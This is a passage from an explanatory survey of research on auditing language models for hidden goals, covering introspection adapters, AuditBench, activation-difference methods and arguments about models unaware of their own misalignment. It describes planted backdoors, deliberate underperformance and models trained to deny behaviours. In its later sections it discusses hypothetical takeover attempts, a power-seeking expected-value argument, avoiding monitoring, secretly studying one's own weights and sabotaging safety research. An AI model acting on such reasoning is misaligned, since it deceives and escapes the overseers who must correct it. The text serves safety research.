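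However, the adapter learned what to say from labelled examples supplied by outsiders, and its mistakes reflect those examples. Shenoy and colleagues tried an adapter on two models that the UK's AI Security Institute had trained to underperform on purpose. With the adapter, 33.0% of answers reported some kind of deliberate underperformance, compared with 15.8% for similar models without this behaviour. But the details were usually wrong, such as that the model would answer questions on current events incorrectly unless it was given a password. Passwords came from the adapter's training set, so the result looks more like a classifier choosing the nearest label it knows than a model examining itself.

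Most of these reports would probably also fail Binder and colleagues' test of whether a stronger model with the same training data could give the same answer. Anyone who read 270 answers full of Harry Potter could name the topic. Shenoy and colleagues leave this test for future work and don't claim that their adapters introspect in that sense. The side effects that Yoshida and colleagues studied would make a better test, since someone reading customer-service conversations couldn't easily tell that training on them had made a model more willing to help with fraud.

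A correct report about a hidden topic meets the basic definition of introspection, since the question contains no clue and the answer changes with the weights. However, only the combined network qualifies. The fine-tuned model on its own nearly always gets the topic wrong, so it would be misleading to say that it knew the answer all along.

### Behaviours, not mechanisms

None of these methods gets a model to explain how its weights produce a behaviour. The correct answers in training were topics, headlines, facts, behaviours and changes in safety. Two copies that produce the same behaviour in different ways have the same correct answer, so training encourages the adapter to ignore the difference.

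The labels can also be wrong, as they would be if trainers rewarded the button-seeking network for saying that it wants light. Shenoy and colleagues labelled each model with the behaviour they had tried to teach it, and included models that never showed that behaviour when tested. Leaving those models out of one category made little difference to the results, but including them means that an adapter can learn to report what was in a model's training examples, whether or not the model acts on it. Chen and colleagues reduce this problem by checking that each change worked, and Yoshida and colleagues avoid it by measuring behaviour first.

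Another of Shenoy and colleagues' tests shows that a correct report can leave out an important detail. They fine-tuned nine models to obey harmful requests written in a cipher and reply in the same cipher. For seven of the nine, the adapter's reports led to a correct guess that the model would comply with harmful requests. The reports never mentioned a cipher, although the harmful behaviour depended on it.

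Chen and colleagues come closest to locating a mechanism, using the Reader's weights rather than its words. They took a sentence claiming that a change had taught the model to refuse dangerous requests, and calculated which of the Reader's weights most affected the sentence's probability. They then set the corresponding 0.5% of weight rows in the original Qwen3 14B to zero. Refusals of harmful requests rose from 57.9% to 64.1%. When they used a sentence about refusing less, refusals fell to 55.4%. The same calculation on an untrained Qwen3 didn't separate the two sentences, so training the Reader had made its weights more informative about refusal. The method identifies about 10,000 rows related to refusal, but doesn't explain what any of them does.

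Training a model to describe mechanisms would require many networks whose mechanisms are already known. Goel and colleagues mention projects such as Tracr, which builds transformers with known properties for testing interpretability methods. These networks could supply correct answers about mechanisms, but an adapter trained on them might do no better on an ordinary language model than the topic adapter did on the news.

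## On the same hidden goal, do self-reports or outside tools find more?

A model's report about itself is most useful when it reveals something an investigator would otherwise have missed. To measure this, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they know and investigators who haven't been told it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using the version of Claude that exploits the supposed biases of reward models.

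### An audit of one hidden goal

To plant the goal, the researchers first trained the model on invented documents about errors that reward models make, then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model went on to exploit other errors from the documents too, which is the main reason to describe it as having a goal and not just a list of habits. The researchers also trained it not to disclose the goal, so it did not admit to having it when asked directly.

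That silence is hard to interpret. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of a fictional backstory about the same biases, in which researchers discover that language models never mention reward models when asked why they behave oddly, partly because the models don't know why. A model trained on a text like this might deny its goal because it had read that models like it do so, whether or not it had access to the goal itself.

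Four teams then searched the model for anything concerning, without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the goal. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts meant to provoke revealing behaviour.

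All three had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell how much they would have found with only one. The two also give different evidence. With the weights, investigators can use a sparse autoencoder to show that features for reward-model biases are active in an ordinary conversation. The training data contained documents that described those biases in plain words, which investigators would not have if nobody had planted the goal.

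The right tools don't guarantee success either. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a language-model agent chat access, data analysis and interpretability tools. The agent solved the same game in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and in 42% when they pooled findings from many runs.

In the closest test of self-report, the Llama version of this model with an introspection adapter reported some of its habits but never the goal behind them. The human teams did better at finding the goal, but they examined a different model, and three of the teams could read its training data.

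Self-report did better on the two deliberately underperforming models from the UK's AI Security Institute. Ten other detection methods had failed to identify these models reliably, but the adapter that Shenoy and colleagues trained gave at least a vague warning.

### Fifty-six models and one investigator

AuditBench allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another steers users towards emotional attachment, and another invents citations about AI safety.

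The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then trained each model not to admit the behaviour, using either a milder or a stronger method. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging admission give 56 models.

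Before that last step, all the models trained on documents often described their behaviour when asked, but most of those trained on demonstrations didn't do so reliably. A model can repeat a description it has read, but one that has only practised a behaviour may have no description to give, so it may not be hiding anything when it says nothing.

The investigator is another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target, and the researchers give it one other tool at a time. After writing 25,000 tokens, it lists ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and a separate model checks whether any of them is right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool, which gave 896 runs per tool.

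Shenoy and colleagues used the same procedure to compare their adapters with the other tools. The investigator succeeded in 59% of runs with an introspection adapter, 53% with the next-best method and 44% with the best tool that reads the model's internals. The adapter's raw answers to direct questions included at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models, so the investigator often failed to use or recognise a correct report.

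### How much the ranking means

A run succeeds if even one of its ten guesses is correct, so at a success rate of 59%, the share of correct guesses could be as low as 6%. The score is useful to an investigator who can check each guess, but it doesn't measure how far anyone should trust a single report. This matters especially for the adapters, because they often invent behaviours.

The six-point lead is also small compared with the differences between models. An investigator with only chat found one behaviour, a strong concern for animal welfare, in 60 of 64 runs. On one of the models trained to oppose AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16. If success rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the average over 56 models has a standard error of

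$$\frac{40}{\sqrt{56}} \approx 5.3 \text{ points}$$

The standard deviation here is only a plausible guess. The tools were all tested on the same models, so the difference between two tools may be more certain than either tool's average. But there are only 14 distinct behaviours, and a different 14 might reverse the tools' ranking.

How the researchers trained the models changed the success rate by more than six points. Averaged over all the tools in AuditBench, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents with the milder discouragement, and in 22.2% on models trained on demonstrations with the stronger one. On the models trained on demonstrations with the stronger discouragement, no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

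The leading score has changed too. Sheshadri and colleagues found a fault in the data for the stronger training, which had taught some models to add a made-up user reply to their answers. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. The table shows some of the new results.

| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many automatically written openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
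| Many automatically written conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many automatically written beginnings for the model's own replies | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Summaries from a general-purpose behavioural audit | 30.9% |
| A steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

The best outside method now scores 58.0%, almost the same as the adapters' 59%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Shenoy and colleagues appear to have used the earlier models, judging by their lower figure for the next-best method. Until someone runs the adapters on the corrected models, the evidence doesn't show that trained self-reports are better than the best behavioural testing.

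The 58.0% also comes mostly from one kind of model. Continuing plain text revealed the behaviour in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents. The four groups are equal in size, so the average for the two groups trained on demonstrations must be about 31%. The method probably works so well on models trained on documents because they tend to write more such documents when given an opening. The method may therefore be recovering the training text more than detecting a goal.

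Using the honesty vector gave worse results than leaving it out, because it made models admit to faults they didn't have and the investigator then followed these false leads.

Tools that read a model's internals helped in some cases. On a model that opposed AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised the investigator's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16 by showing features for AI governance and criticism of government. On a model that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder showed features for competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and never guessed the behaviour. None of the internal tools helped with a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Having that model write the user's messages did help, because it wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic.

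### Comparing activations before and after fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for a planted behaviour without prompting for it at all. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of unrelated web text and subtracted one set of activations from the other. For the token at position j, the average difference is

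$$\bar{\delta}_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_j(x_n) - h^{\text{base}}_j(x_n)\big)$$

where x_n is a passage, N is the number of passages, and h^ft and h^base are the middle-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original models. They used only the first five positions.

Averaging removes whatever depends on the passage. Suppose the activations had two numbers and the differences on three passages were (0.9, 0.4), (1.1, −0.5) and (1.0, 0.1). The average is (1.0, 0.0). Fine-tuning shifted the first number by about 1.0 on every passage, so that shift remains in the average, while its effect on the second number varied with the text and cancelled out.

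The researchers decoded the average in two ways. They inserted it into a prompt that repeats words, so that the model's next token names what the vector represents. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations as a steering vector and read what the model wrote. One model had learned to love cats from training only on number sequences. Its vector decoded to words such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when steered and asked for a joke about a barista, the model wrote about cosy coffee for cat lovers.

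An agent based on GPT-5 then received the results and investigated 33 models, and its description of each was graded from 1 to 5. For most kinds of model, a grade of 2 required only the broad topic of the fine-tuning, while a 4 required details.

| What the agent had | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
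| No activation differences, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

These results look much better than those of internal tools on AuditBench, but the task was easier because naming the topic was usually enough for a grade of 2. A topic also doesn't specify a goal. If both networks in the lamp example had learned from the same episodes, their vectors might both decode to "lamp" and "button", and we still couldn't tell which of the two each network was pursuing.

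To find out why the trace was so strong, Minder and colleagues removed it. They replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model:

$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{base}} + (I - P)\,h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar{\delta}\,\bar{\delta}^{\top}}{\lVert\bar{\delta}\rVert^2}$$

P keeps only the part of a vector that lies along the average difference, and I − P keeps the rest. With the replacement, all three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two became better at predicting unrelated text. Those two had evidently overfitted by learning to keep one subject active all the time, because every fine-tuning example concerned that subject.

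The trace shrank when the training data was more varied. Adding one unrelated passage for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened it considerably, and when there were as many unrelated passages as examples, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Broad training, the kind that turns a text predictor into an assistant, left little or no readable trace, so a goal that formed during such training would be much harder to find with this method. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also states in its subtitle that the interpretability of such test models depends strongly on how researchers train them.

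### Asking another model about the activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs by training an adapter on a copy of the model they wanted to study. They put placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". At each placeholder, they added an activation v from the target model to the oracle's own activation h:

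$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

The double bars denote length. The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the same length as h before adding it to h. If h is (3, 4), with length 5, and v is (0, 2), with length 2, the rescaled v is (0, 5) and the sum is (3, 9). Activations from different layers can have very different sizes, and rescaling makes them comparable.

The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about instructions given to the target model, making yes-or-no judgements about texts, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it received. All the training activations came from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracle, without further training, on models fine-tuned to keep secrets.

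In one test, the target model gave hints about a word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that reads internals. For models secretly following a coded instruction, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier tool scored 52%. On two of three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle at least matched the best method that used only prompts. It also identified the topic of fine-tuning from the activation differences that Minder and colleagues used, about as well as their method did.

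Asking the target directly can still work better when it has no reason to hide the answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. Oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 35%. When asked directly, the fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the same facts.

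*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and then answer from that text, as any reader could. This can't explain success on the secret words, which were absent from the prompts, but it makes other results hard to judge. Karvonen and colleagues also report that their oracles often guess wrong without expressing doubt.

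An activation oracle also makes the distinction between self-report and outside tool less clear. Like an introspection adapter, it can be a small adapter on the original model, trained to answer in words. With the introspection adapter, the model answers using the weights that fine-tuning changed. The oracle doesn't contain those changed weights and receives only some of the activations they produce. It is therefore an outside observer whose representations are very similar to those of the model it observes, much like Li and colleagues' explainers.

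### Have newer methods changed the order?

Several methods from 2026 have been promising on narrower tests, but none clearly changes the order on AuditBench. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two methods on the benchmark. One amplifies differences between the next-token predictions of the fine-tuned and original models, to expose words that the fine-tuned model seldom produces. The other works directly on the weights. It breaks the change in a weight matrix into a sum of simple patterns and keeps only the largest:

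$$\Delta W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top} \;\approx\; \sigma_1 u_1 v_1^{\top}$$

Each σ_i is the size of a pattern, and u_i and v_i are its output and input directions. The simplified change isolates the planted behaviour, so most of the relevant change lies in one direction. This agrees with Bozoukov and colleagues' finding that one direction was enough to produce correct self-reports.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from a suspicion and test it by training. If a model already has a behaviour that rarely shows, it should need only a few adjustable weights to learn to show it openly. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples, allowing only a fraction p of the weights to change, and calculate

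$$R(p) = \frac{e(p)}{e(1)}$$

where e(p) is how strongly the model then shows the behaviour and e(1) is the result when all the trainable weights can change. In the larger models, these are the weights of an adapter.

The method was tested on Qwen3.6 35B, which sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the adapter's weights free to change, R was 0.64 for false claims about running code, but 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs. An earlier large search for prompts had found the false claims in this model, but not the outbursts or the drug recommendations. Nobody had deliberately trained the model to make the false claims, so this result is better evidence about ordinary training than most results on AuditBench.

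The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the unmodified Qwen3 14B, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviours. But Kane and colleagues had chosen models that showed their behaviour clearly, and they didn't compare the method with others in a realistic audit. An investigator using the method has to know what to test for, whereas the AuditBench investigator has to come up with the hypothesis.

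Other researchers have tried to put internal states into words more reliably with natural language autoencoders, which describe an activation in a sentence or two. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies the method to activation differences between original and fine-tuned models, using prompts that never mention the planted behaviour. One of its scores counts a success if any of several descriptions names the target, so that score has the same weakness as the ten guesses. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that longer training could worsen performance on some auditing tasks.

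*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) planted three objectives in each of two models and used sparse autoencoders to look for them. One objective was to promote an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse. In all six cases, the feature for the objective ranked first among those that distinguished the model's transcripts from ordinary ones. However, the model was already acting on the objective in those transcripts, which makes the feature much easier to find than one for a goal that hasn't yet affected the model's output.

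### Finding a goal and explaining it

All these scores concern what a model does or favours, and a method can score well without explaining how the model's weights produce that behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their oracles' answers don't reveal the underlying mechanism.

Some recent systems do read weights directly. *Weight Oracles* (2026) gives a language model the weights of a small network and asks whether that network contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. The detector scored an AUROC of 0.81 on a varied set of backdoors, where 0.5 is chance. But it had learned statistical signs that accompany backdoors rather than how they work, and its score fell to 0.74 on one type that used a different pathway. Feeding in whole weight matrices also becomes impractical beyond a few million weights.

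*Computation, not weight access* (2026) recounts a report that GPT-6 Astra could read small networks from their raw weights alone. Other researchers reproduced this on game-playing networks with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and showed that the result depended on the weights being intact. Critics dispute whether the models were really reading the weights, and how much reading them helps to predict the effect of an edit. The models were studying other networks, so this was outside investigation even though language models did it.

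The most complete accounts of a mechanism still come from tracing computations and testing them by intervention, as researchers did with the Sokoban network and the addition of 36 and 59. The table compares the methods on each kind of knowledge, using evidence from planted behaviours and from experiments on internal states and computations.

| Method | Goal | Current state | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
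| Plain questioning | Often correct for planted tendencies with familiar names; unreliable for unplanted ones and those the model has learned not to admit | Some models notice some injected concepts, but often can't name them | Often a textbook explanation that differs from the traced computation |
| Trained self-report | Finds many planted behaviours, with frequent false reports; missed the one goal behind 52 habits | Can learn to report a particular type of alteration | Can predict the effect of some internal changes; no tested account of a goal's circuit |
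| Behavioural testing | About as good as trained self-report on AuditBench; may miss behaviours that need rare conditions | Shows only what affects the output | Can't distinguish mechanisms that always give the same outputs |
| Internal tools | Good at finding the topic of narrow fine-tuning; weaker than the best behavioural tests on AuditBench | Best supported of the four, through probes and interventions | Detailed for one small planner; partial for language models |

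## What follows if people know a model's goal better than the model does?

An investigator who finds a hidden goal that the model can't state knows that goal better than the model does. *Will misaligned AIs know that they're misaligned?* (Pan, 2025) asks what would follow if such a goal were dangerous and nobody had planted it.

Pan defines a model as misaligned if it acts in a reasonably coherent, goal-directed way across situations and behaves egregiously in some of them. It is unknowingly misaligned if it is less confident than its human overseers about this future behaviour and the goals behind it. The main example is a future version of Claude that is helpful until people hand AI safety research over to it, and then tries to take over. The model might not be able to predict this, but people might discover it by testing the model in provocative situations.

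"Goal" here has the sense of Dennett's intentional stance, so the model doesn't need a mesa-objective in the strict sense. The definition also fits networks that have one. If the button-seeking network had wrongly concluded that it wants light, anyone who had watched it press a disconnected button would know that it seeks the button instead.

### How a model could miss its own goal

Pan's examples all depend on something the model hasn't encountered yet. Developers might filter stories about AI takeovers out of the training data, so that the model doesn't consider taking over until an obvious opportunity arises. Long philosophical reflection or learning how people have treated AI systems might change what it pursues. Or somebody might have trained it to serve them secretly whenever it sees a password, and it might not know about this loyalty until the password appears.

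The password case has the most experimental support. Wang and colleagues' models were poor at reporting that they had a trigger, and Goel and colleagues' adapters never recovered a secret code. The other examples are conjectures about future systems.

One reader of the post found the idea easier to accept for a model that is coherent only within one persona, or character, at a time. Such a persona might know its current state well but be unable to say what a different persona would do later in a long conversation. Pan agreed.

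The opposite mistake is possible too. Pan mentions a character in the television comedy *Parks and Recreation* who expects to turn against the government one day but never does.

### The 4.5% estimate

Pan guesses how likely it is that people would know a misaligned model's goals better than the model does in the near future. Three conditions would have to hold.

| Condition | Guess | Main considerations |
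|---|---|---|
| Weak introspection: the model can't learn its values through privileged access to its internal states | 25% | Some experiments have succeeded, though often after training the model to introspect |
| Weak reflection: it can't learn them from its past behaviour or by reasoning about future situations | 30% | Philosophical reasoning lags behind coding, and developers may limit how long a model thinks |
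| One-sided research: it can't learn them by experimenting on itself, but people can | 60% | A messy set of drives may be hard to audit, and developers would guard against secret research |

Multiplying the guesses gives

$$0.25 \times 0.30 \times 0.60 = 0.045$$

or 4.5% of misaligned models. This is correct if the conditions are independent, or if each later guess already assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Pan doesn't specify either. If we call the conditions A, B and C, the general rule is

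$$P(A \text{ and } B \text{ and } C) = P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid A, B)$$

where P(B | A) is the probability of B when A is true. The conditions are probably not independent. A model that is bad at introspection may be bad at reflection for the same reasons, which would raise P(B | A). The third condition could go either way. A model with both weaknesses would probably also struggle to study itself, but Pan points out that if a goal is hard for the model to find, people may fail to find it too. The table keeps Pan's three guesses as the overall probabilities and varies only how the conditions are related. The figures in the middle rows are invented.

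| Relation between the conditions | P(B given A) | P(C given A and B) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30% | 60% | 4.5% |
| Weak introspection usually comes with weak reflection | 60% | 60% | 9% |
| The same, and such models are also bad at studying themselves | 60% | 80% | 12% |
| Weak introspection usually comes with weak reflection, but people can't find the goal either | 60% | 30% | 4.5% |
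| Strongest possible positive relation | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| The first two never occur together | 0% | – | 0% |

The result can't exceed 25%, because all three conditions can't hold more often than the least likely one does.

The first guess also looks low for current models, given how little self-knowledge Blandfort and Pawar found. Raising the chance of weak introspection to 75% and keeping the other guesses the same would give 13.5%. Pan has later systems in mind, which may be better at introspection, especially if developers train them for it.

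The three conditions are also stricter than Pan's definition. Under that definition, a model that vaguely suspected what its goal was would count as unknowingly misaligned if people studying it had strong evidence, even though it had learned something by introspection. This is another reason to think the estimate is too low. Pan calls the numbers very quick guesses, and expects higher ones for weaker models or if developers deliberately kept models from learning about themselves.

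### Would ignorance make a model harmless?

A model might seem safe as long as it doesn't know its goal, because scheming, in which a model deceives its trainers to gain power later, seems to require knowing what the power is for. Theories of how a model might influence its own training generally assume some self-knowledge of this kind.

Pan replies that a suspicion is enough. A model might reason that if it turns out to have a long-term goal, power will be useful for almost any such goal, and that if it has none, nothing is lost by seeking power. Let p be the probability it gives to having such a goal, G its gain from power in that case, and c the cost of seeking power if it has no such goal. Seeking power is then worthwhile when

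$$pG > (1 - p)\,c$$

If c is zero, any p above zero is enough, and the argument depends heavily on that assumption. With p at 2% and G at 100, the left side is 2. The right side is 0.98 if c is 1, but 4.9 if c is 5. A model that valued honesty for its own sake, with or without a long-term goal, could have a c large enough that deception would not be worthwhile.

Training might even discourage a schemer from working out its goal. If developers penalise long reasoning and monitor what the model writes, thinking about its goal wastes effort and risks exposure. Pan suggests that such a model might put off doing so until it was well into an attempt to take over.

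A model could also do harm without scheming. It might seek reward, or follow a jumble of drives that suit different situations, and deceive its users to get a good score without any idea of how it would act elsewhere. Even after its first bad act, it might not realise it was misaligned, because separate copies of a model may not share memories, and cheating on a test is weak evidence that it would try to seize power.

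Another objection is that a model too weak to know its own goal would be too weak to be dangerous. Pan answers that introspection is a different skill from strategy, hacking or persuasion, so a model could lack it and still have the others. This seems right, since current models are already much better at some skills than at others. Pan concedes that if a model has had no chance to investigate its goals, its developers' security measures are probably working to some extent.

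### Why lie detectors and confessions would miss the goal

A lie detector for a language model checks whether what the model says differs from what it represents as true. A model that doesn't expect to do anything egregious can deny that it will without lying, so the detector finds no difference. The button-seeking network that believes it wants light would pass such a test while giving a false answer.

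Confessions also fail, because a model can't confess a goal it doesn't know it has. Reading its reasoning would not help much either if it never thinks about the situation in which it would misbehave. These methods all rely on the model's self-knowledge, so they work best on a model that knows its goal and hides it. A model that doesn't know its goal might be less careful to hide its behaviour, which would make it easier to catch. But Pan expects even a model that only suspects it has a long-term goal to be secretive.

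If people know a model's goal better than the model does, behavioural tests and interpretability tools are a better way to learn about that goal than asking the model, because they don't need the model to know anything about itself. The evidence that people know the goal better also has to come from these methods.

### Could a model discover its goal by reasoning?

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Herd (2025) expects capable models to work out their goals for themselves. He imagines a "SuperClaude" assembling product reviews for a user. After sorting the reviews, it asks why it did so. It answers that it was evaluating the product, because the user had asked it to. It could stop there or go on to ask why it does what users ask.

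Herd gives several reasons to expect a model to examine its top-level goal. Training rewards a model for clarifying its subgoals, and nothing clearly prevents it from reasoning about its top-level goal in the same way. Goals in network weights are imprecise, so a model pursuing its goal has a reason to work out exactly what that goal is. Long-term memory could then make its conclusion permanent.

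SuperClaude's conclusion about its goal is hard to predict. It might decide that its goal is to follow instructions or to be helpful, harmless and honest. It might also decide that "following instructions" only ever meant acting on suggestions in its input, and that it can supply those suggestions itself. Reasoning also makes the model consider situations unlike any in its training, such as running the world, where the values that worked well in training may have very different implications.

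Training might prevent this, because a model that changes goals halfway through a task usually fails it. Herd thinks the resulting resistance to changing goals will be too weak. Once the model stops changing goals during training, training no longer strengthens that resistance, so it will be barely strong enough for the situations that training included. Developers could train the model never to question its top goal, but they would also want it to reason well about subgoals and users' intentions, and Herd doubts that training could separate the two kinds of reasoning.

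A reader of the post distinguished reasoning about a goal from changing it. People can wonder why they get thirsty, but they can't reason their way out of thirst. The reader argued that developers train models so heavily to follow instructions that reasoning alone is unlikely to remove the tendency.

A related problem is that a model can sometimes give itself a goal by concluding that it has one. If the button-seeking network imagines the wire being cut and finds that it would still press the button, it has learned something that was already true. But if SuperClaude decides that its purpose is to solve hard problems, storing that decision in memory and acting on it makes it true. Herd uses "top-level goals" mainly to mean whatever goals the system decides to treat as top-level. A model can hardly be wrong about its goals in that sense, though it can be very wrong beforehand about what it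 will decide.

This makes the two positions more compatible than they look. Pan lists a change after reflection as one way a model can be unknowingly misaligned, and Herd writes that a model could be unaware of its misalignment until it is nearly smart enough to be dangerous. Pan and Herd differ mainly over how long the model would remain unaware.

There is little direct evidence. In September 2025, Herd knew of no experiment on what happens when a model reasons at length about its goals. He tried it once with Claude Opus 4.1, which could produce many of his arguments but needed a lot of prompting to pursue them. He also cites conversations in which GPT-4o began calling itself "Nova" and said it wanted to survive. These conversations show that a model's stated goals can change during a conversation, but not that the model had discovered a goal it already had.

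### A model with its own weight files

Pan's third condition fails if the model can study itself with the tools that people use. It might do this secretly on computers it has broken into, or it might do it openly as part of its assigned research and hold back what it finds. Pan considers the second route harder to prevent if AI systems do a lot of safety research with little supervision. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that AI systems may eventually be able to understand and edit their own weights.

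A model with access to its own weight files would be in the position of an outside investigator. It could test and alter copies of itself, but it would face the same difficulties as a human researcher, including the risk of mistaking a topic for a goal.

The model might still have some advantages. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it would need less training than a different model to interpret activations like its own. It could also work faster than people and run as many copies at once.

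Several experiments only approximate this situation, because the models in them examined other networks or saw only what researchers had selected for them. In a full test, researchers would plant a goal that the model could not report when asked, then give the model its own weights and ask it to find the goal. They would compare its success with that of a different model examining the same weights.

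### Passing a goal to a successor

A model that can't find its goal in its weights may also be unable to make sure a successor shares it. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) uses this to challenge the common assumption that a capable AI system would improve itself as soon as it could. He writes of AI systems "fearing" and "wanting" things, but notes that his argument works even if these are only metaphors for how they act.

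Suppose people train a system to make paper clips and it considers building a more capable one. It could give the successor a copy of its objective function, the code that scored it in training. If that code rewards each system only for the clips it makes itself, the two would compete for metal. The first system could avoid this by using one shared score for both.

Training the successor on the same objective function doesn't solve the problem, because that function is the base objective and the first system may have learned a different goal. Salib supposes that it learned to value bending metal into the shape of a paper clip. The successor might find that casting clips is faster and come to value casting. It would make more paper clips, but the first system would regard it as a failure.

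Salib supports this with an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys. During training there were always more chests than keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

The first system can copy its objective function because the function is separate code. Its learned goal is spread across billions of weights, and Salib argues that the system could bind a successor to that goal only after fully interpreting the goal. The system would face the same alignment problem with its successor as people face with the system.

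He expects AI systems to recognise this danger first, then become able to improve themselves, and only later become able to align a successor. He therefore predicts that progress will stall at about human level if the systems can influence it.

The simplest way around the difficulty is to make an exact copy, which preserves the goal without anyone having to find it. Salib replies that a goal such as "maximise the metal that *I* bend" would make the copy a competitor, and that large groups often behave in ways that none of their members intended. Both problems would be smaller if each copy did one task and then shut down. Faster hardware would also leave the weights unchanged. Salib accepts that this improvement is fairly low-risk, though he thinks very large increases in speed could change a system's priorities.

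Distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's outputs, may pass on a trait without anyone having to locate it in the teacher's weights. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (2026) reports that students acquired some of their teachers' traits, such as displays of negative emotion, and that removing every example that mentioned the trait did not generally prevent this. Distillation might pass on a goal in the same way, but a system relying on it would not know in advance which of its traits the student would acquire.

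The problem may also be easier for AI systems than for people. *AGI systems & humans will both need to solve the alignment problem*, another LessWrong essay, agrees with Salib that a system would have to solve its own alignment problem. A reader replied that two machine-learning systems are likely to resemble each other more than either resembles a person. If so, the inductive biases of training would make a successor more likely to share its predecessor's goals than human ones. The bending and casting example shows that a successor could still differ in a way that matters.

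A system might also accept the risk. Suppose it could achieve 1 unit of its goal alone, a successor with the same goal could achieve 10, and any other successor would achieve none. If q is the chance that the successor shares its goal, building the successor is the better choice when

$$10q > 1$$

which means whenever q is above 10%. If people were about to replace the system anyway, so that it could achieve only 0.1 units alone, a chance above 1% would be enough. Being unable to guarantee that a goal will survive is therefore a weaker reason for restraint than Salib's argument suggests, unless the system is very averse to risk.

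Salib's argument also requires the system to know something about its goal because, as he acknowledges, a system unaware of its own goals would see no danger in a successor. To see the danger, the system would have to know that it values bending, or at least that it values something other than its training score, while being unable to find that goal in its weights. An unknowingly misaligned system that believed it wanted only paper clips might copy its objective function into a successor, which could then learn yet another goal.

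### Should people tell the model?

People who understood a model's goal better than the model did could choose whether to tell it. Pan suggests that they could state the goal in the model's instructions, along with evidence the model could check. They could also influence what it learned by showing or withholding records of its past behaviour, training it to introspect, or controlling how long it could reflect.

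Telling the model its goal could make it pursue the goal more consistently. A model that had been behaving well to hide its intentions would also lose its reason to do so, and might do less useful work. But people and the model might be able to make a deal. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* (Pan, 2026) gives the example of a scheming model that people have taken out of use. In return for future resources, it could identify cases in which its copies had sabotaged safety research. Both sides might gain, because neither can be confident that later AI systems will share its values.

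Pan expects early misaligned models to be very unsure what they would value after reflection, which makes it hard to know what to offer them in a deal. Payment that a model could spend on many things would suit it better than any particular outcome, but would also give it more freedom to do harm.

Salib's argument suggests that researchers would also take a risk if they showed a model exactly how its weights produced its goal, because they would give it much of what it needed to build a successor with the same goal. Telling it only what the goal was would reveal far less. For now, researchers know little about how a model's weights produce its goal.
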